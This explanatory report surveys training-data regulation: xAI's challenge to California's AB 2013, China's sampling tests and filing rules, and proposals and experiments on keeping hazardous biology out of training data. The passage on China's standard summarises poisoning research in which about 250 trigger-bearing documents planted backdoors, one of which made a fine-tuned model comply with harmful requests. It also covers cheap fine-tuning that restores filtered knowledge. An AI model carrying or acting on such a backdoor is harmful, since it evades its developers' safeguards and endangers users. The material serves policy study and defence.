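xAI comes closest to an answer, but in a different document, the safety framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. xAI (2025) describes filters that watch conversations for narrow topics, such as methods for growing animal viruses in cell cultures, and decline to answer. The filters don't reveal what Grok learned, though a company certain that its model knew nothing of the subject would hardly need them. On nuclear weapons xAI does discuss training, and is "reasonably confident" that its models did not learn from sensitive non-public information. Its reason is that governments guard such information closely, which is no help with virology, where much of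 the research is in published journals.

Johnston would have liked the statute to require developers to disclose material on biological weapons and the steps they took to filter it. A yes-or-no question about pathogen research would reveal little, because every developer that trains on a broad range of web data would answer yes. The legislature would have to name specific categories of material and ask what the developer removed. Outsiders would then need a way to test the answer, and the techniques for that are still developing.

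### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the statute as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it until the case was decided. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. xAI argued that the statute was too vague for anyone to follow, and that applying it to xAI in particular would take the company's property and compel it to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026.

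A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors lack it. xAI makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and keeps its datasets in locations known only to those who need them, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Courts can treat a trade secret as property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without just compensation. According to Mondaq, the takings argument may be stronger for systems released before the legislature passed AB 2013, because their developers paid for data without warning that they would have to describe it.

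Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had described the industry in general, not its own data. The company had not shown, for example, that its datasets differed in size from its competitors' or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, as PPC Land reports. On appeal, California argues that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

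Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty, so xAI needs to explain why its position is different. But those companies published almost nothing that a rival could use, which makes their compliance weaker evidence against xAI than it seems. If summaries like theirs are enough, xAI can comply without revealing any secrets, though users will learn very little. Requiring a list of sources might tell users something, but it would also make xAI's claim much more serious. The company argues that even a partial list could show rivals what to collect, which is plausible for an unusual archive that nobody else has thought of, though not for the public web.

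The vagueness claim concerns the same uncertainty. xAI asked in its complaint whether a developer can give "the Internet" as a source or must name "state and federal court websites" and the "Library of Congress" (PPC Land quotes all three). Bernal thought the twelve topics made the duty clear enough, and noted that xAI had used the allegedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. But a company's lawyers most need to know how much a developer has to write about each topic, and the list doesn't specify that.

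Bernal left one ambiguity in the wording unresolved. The statute refers first to data the developer used to "train" a system and then to datasets used in its "development". The start-up that fine-tuned a downloaded model could read "train" as covering only the few thousand examples it added, but "development" might require it to describe the original developer's data, which it has never seen.

### Compelled speech

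The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. The outcome of a compelled-speech case depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What it applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, such as a company's views on controversial subjects | A compelling interest, and a rule tightly fitted to it |
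| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to the state's interest, without an undue burden |

xAI wanted strict scrutiny, and it had a recent precedent. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, considered a state law that made social media companies report on six categories of content. As Midpage summarises the decision, the court held that the reports were non-commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applied. xAI argued that AB 2013 was similar because California hoped to influence what Grok says by exposing data that the state considers biased.

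Bernal disagreed, in an opinion reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. He traced the remark about bias to the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the bill's text. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough for their purpose. Such information helps people choose between products, which makes it commercial speech.

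Bernal then had to choose between the two tests that are easier for the state to pass, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, which favored *Zauderer*, the more lenient test. But the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* except for rules against misleading advertising, and it has used *Central Hudson* for advertisements that were not misleading. AB 2013 does not concern advertising, so he chose *Central Hudson*.

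xAI had argued that the information was of doubtful value to consumers. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of it. He nevertheless saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which is short of the likelihood that an injunction requires. With more evidence, he wrote, xAI might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions, or that the law goes further than it needs to. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial enough interest.

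His own example could weaken the state's case. The consumer with a question about medical data would not find the answer on OpenAI's page, and Anthropic's description of its sources is no more specific. xAI could cite the lack of detail in its competitors' summaries as evidence that the law does not advance its purpose. California could respond by demanding more detail, but that would increase the law's burden and strengthen the trade secret claim.

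### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). It also asked the Supreme Court to reject the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in a 2025 case about drug-price reporting, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. In that brief xAI (2026) presents itself as an outsider to the pharmaceutical industry that the decision nevertheless harms.

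Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. They call the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and give examples of people who might need one, such as a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, or a financial adviser who owes clients a duty of care and cannot rely on an opaque tool. They rely on *Stolfi* to argue that a factual report can be commercial speech even if it doesn't propose a sale. Columbia University's Knight Institute also wants relaxed review for accurate information about products, and its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) finds no sign of an undue burden.

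The burden on a frontier developer has been light so far, since OpenAI met its duty, or believes it did, in five short paragraphs. It could be heavier for a small firm that updates its model every few weeks and has to check its summary each time.

The comparison to an ingredient label is a good defence of disclosure in general but a poor description of what developers have published. A person with a nut allergy can use a food label because the manufacturer has to name the nuts. OpenAI's summary is closer to a label that reads "produce from farms and suppliers". Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, give a stronger example in favour of disclosure. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, but they found it because they could inspect the dataset itself. A developer who had trained on the same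 images could have met the duty to give a source by describing them as publicly available, perhaps without knowing that the dataset contained abuse material.

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, a fair question because the statute's list of topics is open-ended. The court had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. Since the appeal concerns only temporary relief, xAI could lose it and still win later on a fuller record.

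Whitmer and Rashkovich, who took part in the brief for California, warn that a victory for xAI would be a roadmap for attacking SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports the same concern among legal experts. SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013, because a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is much closer to an opinion on a controversial subject than is the date it began collecting web pages. For the same reason, a ruling that upheld AB 2013 because its disclosures are plain facts might not protect SB 53.

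Even if California won completely, developers would still be free to choose their training data. A company could add a library of pathogen genomes to its next training run, describe it as publicly available scientific data, and probably comply. If it lied, the state could sue, but would first need evidence of what was in the training data. An honest summary affects what a developer trains on only when a reader can act on it. For example, a customer might buy elsewhere, or a copyright owner might sue. Someone worried about pathogen research has no comparable remedy, because AB 2013 doesn't forbid training on it and the summaries published so far don't show whether the training data includes it.

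## China's sampling checks on training data

California only asks developers to describe their training data, whereas China also restricts what they may train on. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information unless another law exempts them, and try to make the data accurate and diverse. The Measures also ban several kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

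These duties are too general to test training data against. The figures come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, specifies how many items a provider must sample and what share must pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and has applied since 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it. Its catalogue entry classes it as recommended, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because its stated purposes include supporting the filings that many of them must make with the regulator.

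### From the first sample to the filing

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on posts from a web forum. Before collecting anything, it must check a random sample of the posts. If more than 5% contain "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not collect from the forum. After collection it must sample again, and it may not train on the posts if they exceed the same limit. Each domain name, data supplier or open dataset counts as a separate source.

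The company must then filter all the data, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or human spot checks. To test the result, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% of them must be free of banned content. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must pass. The 2025 standard applies both tests separately to text, images, audio and video. It also moves these pass rates from the main text to an appendix of reference methods, though the 5% limit on sources remains a requirement.

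The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.

The company then tests the model's output. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of those risks. The company also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

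The limit on wrongful refusals is a sensible idea that SB 1047 and SB 53 lack, and it could protect defenders from an overcautious model. But the questions a model has to answer need only cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a hospital asking about flaws in its software isn't protected. The 90% pass rate also suits offensive speech better than weapons, where a single answer can do serious harm. A model could give banned answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass, even if one of those answers was a working recipe for a nerve agent.

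The company reports the results when it files its service with the regulator. Under TC260's document, it can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for the assessment's legal section must sign the report. The report may conclude that the service only partly meets the requirements if it explains the failures, and TC260's document does not require the regulator to reject such a filing.

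The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most popular chatbots. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a provider files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China and its generative service with the provincial office. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration. A live application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so a provider needs the number by launch.

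### Which content the rules target

The 2025 standard keeps TC260's list of 31 risks, divided into five groups. Reviewers of training data look for the 29 risks in the first four groups. The other two concern wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum keywords for each | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 |
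| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | None set | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in specialised services | 2 | None set | 20 |

Three of the 29 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, inciting separatism, and harming national security, interests or image. Two more, "false and harmful information" and other content prohibited by law, are vague enough to include political speech. The rest of the first group covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography. By this count, between a tenth and a sixth of the risks are political, but they get more than an equal share of the keywords. The table's minimums allocate 2,500 keywords to particular risks, and 600 of those go to the three plainly political ones.

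TC260's 2024 document also forbids training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. This restriction is political and doesn't depend on any percentage. The academics Zou and Zhang read the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety of information content in public services. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) objects that political requirements are increasingly built into Chinese AI systems.

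Malware and biological or chemical weapons are not on the list. TC260 mentions them only in its chapter of general provisions, as dangers providers should pay attention to, and the 2025 standard has no such chapter. A regulator might classify a weapons manual under national security or other prohibited content. But a company could train on working attack code or research on dangerous viruses without failing any sampling test, because reviewers aren't asked to count such material.

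### What a sample of 4,000 can find

Suppose a company has ten billion documents and 5% of them contain banned content. A random sample of 4,000 will include about 200 of these. The company passes only if the sample contains no more than 160 bad documents, so it has roughly one chance in 500 of passing. If only 3% of the documents are bad, the sample will contain about 120, and the company will almost always pass. A few reviewers can therefore tell a 5% problem from a 3% one in a collection too large for anyone to read in full.

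Now suppose 250 of the ten billion documents are hazardous. The expected number in a sample of 4,000 is 4,000 × 250 ÷ 10,000,000,000, or 0.0001, so only about one sample in 10,000 would include a hazardous document. Even then the company would pass, because one bad item is far below the limit of 160. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous document, reviewers would need to read about 120 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about a thousand working years.

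The automated check would reach more of the 250 documents. A tenth of the collection would contain about 25 of them, and the full filter would process them all. But the software finds only what its keywords and classifiers recognise. The pass rate gives the company no reason to improve them for rare material, because a filter that missed all 250 documents would score almost exactly the same as one that caught them all.

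The figure of 250 comes from an experiment on poisoning, which means planting documents in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger phrase does.

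Models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the other documents were of similar length, a sample of 4,000 documents from that data would contain only about 0.006 poisoned ones on average.

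A small number of poisoned documents can affect a model, and the sampling test becomes less likely to find them as collections grow. Doubling the collection halves the chance of drawing a poisoned document, but the attacker needs about as many documents as before. Attackers can also put these documents on public web pages, where a developer may unknowingly collect them.

The result has limits. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean data. They did produce a more dangerous backdoor in fine-tuning, where a trigger made a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Success again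 depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data. But a backdoor is a simple behaviour, and the experiments don't show how many documents a model needs to learn a difficult subject such as biology.

The 2025 standard requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. An assessor checks that the provider has a method and has kept records of applying it. The standard sets no pass rate, and a provider could satisfy the assessor with an honest search that missed a backdoor's trigger.

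The standard's record-keeping rules may be more useful than sampling for finding rare material. A company must keep collection records, such as the time and source, for data it gathers itself. Officials who suspected a particular website could look for it in those records. They could also search all ten billion documents for a distinctive phrase. Both methods require knowing what to look for, which is possible for a named pathogen but much harder for a secret trigger.

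### Inspections and penalties

Chinese regulators can demand more than California can under AB 2013. During an inspection, a provider must explain the sources and types of its training data and how it labelled that data, and must give technical and data support. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. That confidentiality would answer much of xAI's complaint about California's law, since a competitor would learn nothing from the inspection.

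The Interim Measures set no fines of their own but refer to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. Losing access to the Chinese market would probably worry a large provider more than a fine the size of California's. For services offered from abroad, the regulator can ask other authorities to take technical measures, which in practice could mean blocking the services.

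Providers had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered applications. The regulator added 133 filed services in September and October. At that pace, officials probably rely heavily on the companies' own reports.

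Published enforcement has mostly concerned what users see. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated material. The measures included warnings, orders to fix the problem and penalties for the individuals responsible. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports a larger campaign whose first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information. *China TMT*, a digest from the law firm Bird & Bird, describes AI enforcement as "significantly intensified" in late 2025, but its first example is a new batch of filings.

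None of these cases concerns the make-up of a company's training data, and regulators appear to have announced no penalty for failing the sampling tests. Companies may be complying, officials may be settling problems privately during filing, or nobody may be checking closely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

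### Research, internal use and downloaded weights

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could train a model on any of the 29 kinds of banned content and use it internally without ever filing a report under these rules. This exemption makes sense if the main concern is what the public reads, but less sense for dangerous capabilities, because models can do harm before release. The agents in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

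The rules also fit open-weight models poorly. The Measures regulate organisations and individuals that provide a service, including through a programmable interface, but they don't mention publishing weights. DeepSeek releases its weights, and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that it has also filed a service. If the published model is the one behind that service, anyone who downloads it benefits from whatever data checks DeepSeek carried out. But a developer that publishes weights and runs no public service in mainland China has no clear duty to do the checks.

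A company that builds a public chatbot in China on someone else's weights is a provider, and TC260's document requires it to choose a model that has been through the filing process. Someone who runs the same weights privately has no such duty.

The 2025 standard covers models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone, when a provider supplies them as a service. The user must activate the model through an official channel, and the device must have a keyword filter, keep safety logs and receive updates. Providers filed three such phone services in September and October 2026. As with other safeguards, a person who downloads only the weights can run the model without these controls.

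## Keeping hazardous biology out of training data

China's sampling tests cover political, offensive or unlawful content, and reviewers don't have to count research on dangerous viruses. Several American proposals would do nearly the opposite, leaving most training data alone and restricting a small part of biology, on the theory that a model is less useful for making a virus more dangerous if it never learned the relevant science. Since 2025, researchers have published several experiments that test this theory by training one model with the material and another without it.

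### A ban, a threshold and a scale

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a response to a Senate working group's plan for AI policy, asks Congress to ban AI models from training on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern", the US government's term for legitimate biological research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. For narrow systems, such as a model that only designs proteins, it suggests "appropriate restrictions" instead, which might include keeping the most hazardous information out of training.

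The recommendation is one paragraph long and doesn't specify who would decide which research is the most dangerous or how far the ban extends. If a developer has to leave out a paper on how a virus spreads, it might also have to leave out the newspaper articles, lectures and textbooks that explain the paper's findings.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that biological models would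 therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones. But the order only required companies to report, so they could still train on data from any virus. President Trump revoked the order after 15 months (Longterm Wiki).

Even the lower threshold was high for biology, where useful models can be small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Their largest had three billion weights and trained on about 315 billion units of data. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per unit, training it took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one eighteenth of the threshold. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a company that used 10²⁴ operations to train a model on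 40% genomes and 60% ordinary text would not have had to report it.

The most detailed proposal would control access to the data before any developer gets it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes five "biosecurity data levels". According to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), the idea grew out of a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary conference endorsed controls on data.

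### How graded access would work

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe what each level would contain and which controls would apply, though they call the levels preliminary. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, where anyone could use it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use the data | Main controls |
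|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities | Also hardware keys, and hidden marks that trace leaks |
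| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | Also a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes a variant more dangerous than the natural virus, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening | Also the closest monitoring inside that environment |

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how mutations in a virus that infects people affect its resistance to a drug. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, probably at level 3. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision within a guaranteed time, and the laboratory could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules and review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself, or delegate them to some of its members. Congress would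 create the board and staff it with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be independent because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run much of American research oversight, is also the world's largest funder of basic research. They also want the rules to bind private companies. The main American biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that take NIH grants, and much work on biological models happens elsewhere.

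The laboratory's results would go into a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that lets approved users analyse data without taking a copy. A vaccine company that wanted to train a model on the results would send in its code, and the operator would check the output before releasing it. If the data were especially hazardous, the trained weights would have to stay inside too. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers in England access to health records this way, but such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs. Congress would pay public or private bodies to build the platform, and user fees could help cover its running costs.

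Graded access puts the main duties on whoever produces or holds the data. The holder would already have a record of who had used the data and when, whereas the Future of Life Institute's ban would require a regulator to find out what is in a developer's training set. Graded access might also make open-weight models safer to publish. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release weights with less worry if the data needed to fine-tune them for harm were controlled.

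### What filtering removes

Developers already filter some biology data voluntarily. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins who helped write the *Science* proposal, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess and exclude viral data (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They screened over 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms, such as "pathogen", and roughly nine in ten passed because they contained fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier then checked the rest, using less than 1% of the computation that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training.

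The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of knowledge related to biological threats. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

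The test is limited because its questions cover harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and a model can know facts about viruses without being able to guide anyone through laboratory work. The models tested were also much weaker than commercial ones.

Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents that a classifier flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. It showed no significant loss in code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. But the unfiltered model scored so little above chance that the experiment provides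 little evidence about what filtering would do to a frontier model.

Filtering may reduce knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, using models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual words and phrases worked better than removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

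Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The increase in size improved a filtered model's predictions of mutation effects only 36% as much as an unfiltered model's for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference. A law requiring the removal of all viral proteins would therefore give much less protection against some viruses than against others.

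### How the ability comes back

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats to measure how well filtered models use text supplied with a question. They asked the questions with and without a passage containing the answer, and the models did well when they had the passage. A technique that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous material made the models less able to use the passage, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The danger may be smaller than it appears, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring for a highly capable model, which might combine many passages that a novice couldn't understand.

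Adding the missing data back also restores some of the ability. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people and other organisms with complex cells, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues report that when some of them later trained it on viruses from the excluded group, it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the ability came back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

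Their own experiment did include unfiltered models. Training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Larger models cost more to retrain, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. By the earlier estimate, that was less than half a percent of the original training computation.

This result is largely compatible with the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found, though the two seem to conflict. Filtering withstood far more training than the alternatives, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text could undo it in the 6.9-billion-weight model for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they think an attacker would have more trouble getting the data. The test and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might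 need even more expertise.

Their point is stronger for text than for protein sequences, because public databases already hold large numbers of viral proteins. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* warns that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. If most of the protection comes from the data being scarce, a law that controls access to the data could be more effective than one that only requires developers to filter it.

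### What vaccine and surveillance researchers would lose

Filtering is most likely to hurt researchers who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them. A model that predicts how mutations change a viral protein could help a vaccine designer prepare for new variants, but Maiwald and colleagues count a decline in that ability as a success.

Published tests can understate how much filtering weakens a model's knowledge of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in ordinary biology, but they had left virology out of that test because it overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter does most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology.

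Public health laboratories also use genetic sequences to identify a virus and work out which animals it infects. *ViroBench* (2026) compares genome models on these tasks. Models trained on a wide range of viruses consistently beat much larger ones that were not, which suggests that a ban on viral data would weaken surveillance.

One exception was a model that remained highly competitive despite having no viral sequences in its training data, possibly because the genomes of animals and other hosts contain fragments of ancient viruses. BLAST, a conventional program that searches for similar sequences, also did better than some of the AI models. Removing viral sequences from training data might therefore hinder surveillance laboratories less than they fear, but if a model can learn about viruses from their hosts' genomes, it also provides less protection than legislators might expect.

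Supporters of restrictions have proposed ways to limit the burden on research. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access and objects only to posting the data where nobody can track who downloads it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a virology library for trusted users only. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage.

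A developer could also use one training run to produce versions of a model with and without virology knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested this approach on harmless stand-ins for hazardous topics. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later method that the firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Only a separate virology module learns from virology texts, and the developer can delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. With four such modules, one training run produced a model with 16 possible configurations.

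The method matched filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as filtering did. The researchers tested the models on predicting text, not on real tasks, and Anthropic has not used the method in any commercial model. The method wouldn't protect an open-weight model if the developer published the virology module too.

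Outbreaks are harder to plan for because vaccine designers need data on a new virus within days, when information about its dangerous traits is also most sensitive. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. Regulators would have to grant this exception quickly, but NIH committees can take months to consider requests for other sensitive data, such as human genetic data. The exception would also be hard to reverse after the outbreak, once thousands of laboratories had copied the data.

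### Turning a filter into a law

A statute could define the forbidden data fairly clearly if it covered only biological sequences. Databases label viral proteins by the organism they come from, so developers would know what to remove if a rule named particular virus families. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to write rules like this, specifying the pathogen family, the trait under study and the quantity of data. They criticise existing American policy for having scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Their own levels use the same phrase for now, but they acknowledge the board would have to replace it with something more objective.

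Text is much harder to filter. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of identifying harmful documents. The method that did best on artificial examples gave a large model written instructions, but when they added it to their chosen filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge. They suspect that harm is too nuanced to specify in simple instructions, and a statute is also a set of written instructions. A legislature could instead require developers to use an approved classifier. Developers would then know what to do, but the classifier's mistakes would become part of the law.

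At levels 3 and 4, the operator of the secure environment would be well placed to notice a breach because all use would happen on its computers. Data at levels 1 and 2 could leave the holder's computers, so the holder would rely on logs and hidden marks to detect one. Bloomfield and colleagues say that these marks are still hard to preserve when somebody edits the data. A regulator enforcing the Future of Life Institute's ban would have no such records.

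Neither proposal specifies a fine. Graded access offers a simpler sanction, since the operator can refuse further access to anyone who breaks the rules. That could deter a university or vaccine company that needs new data every year, but it would matter much less to somebody who wanted to steal one dataset.

Compliance would probably reduce the danger from novices who download a filtered model and lack the skill to alter it. The benefit against more skilled people depends on how hard the missing data is to get. The framework's limit to newly created data is a serious weakness here. The board would not have to try to recall millions of published sequences, but anyone could still get them.

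Bloomfield and colleagues expect the restrictions to help anyway because they think the most dangerous abilities require more than sequence data. A genome alone may not reveal how easily a virus spreads, but a model trained on laboratory measurements of many variants might learn to predict it. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, describes good datasets as scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, so controls on new measurements could still come early enough. But several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, public data may be enough to produce dangerous abilities, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept they would have to revise their levels. They also say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories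 adopts similar rules.

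## Proving what a model was trained on

A developer could evade a ban on hazardous virology data by training on the banned papers and telling the regulator it had left them out. To expose the lie, the regulator would need evidence beyond the developer's account. It could search the data, test the finished model, check a record made during training, or monitor the chips used to train it.

### Searching the data

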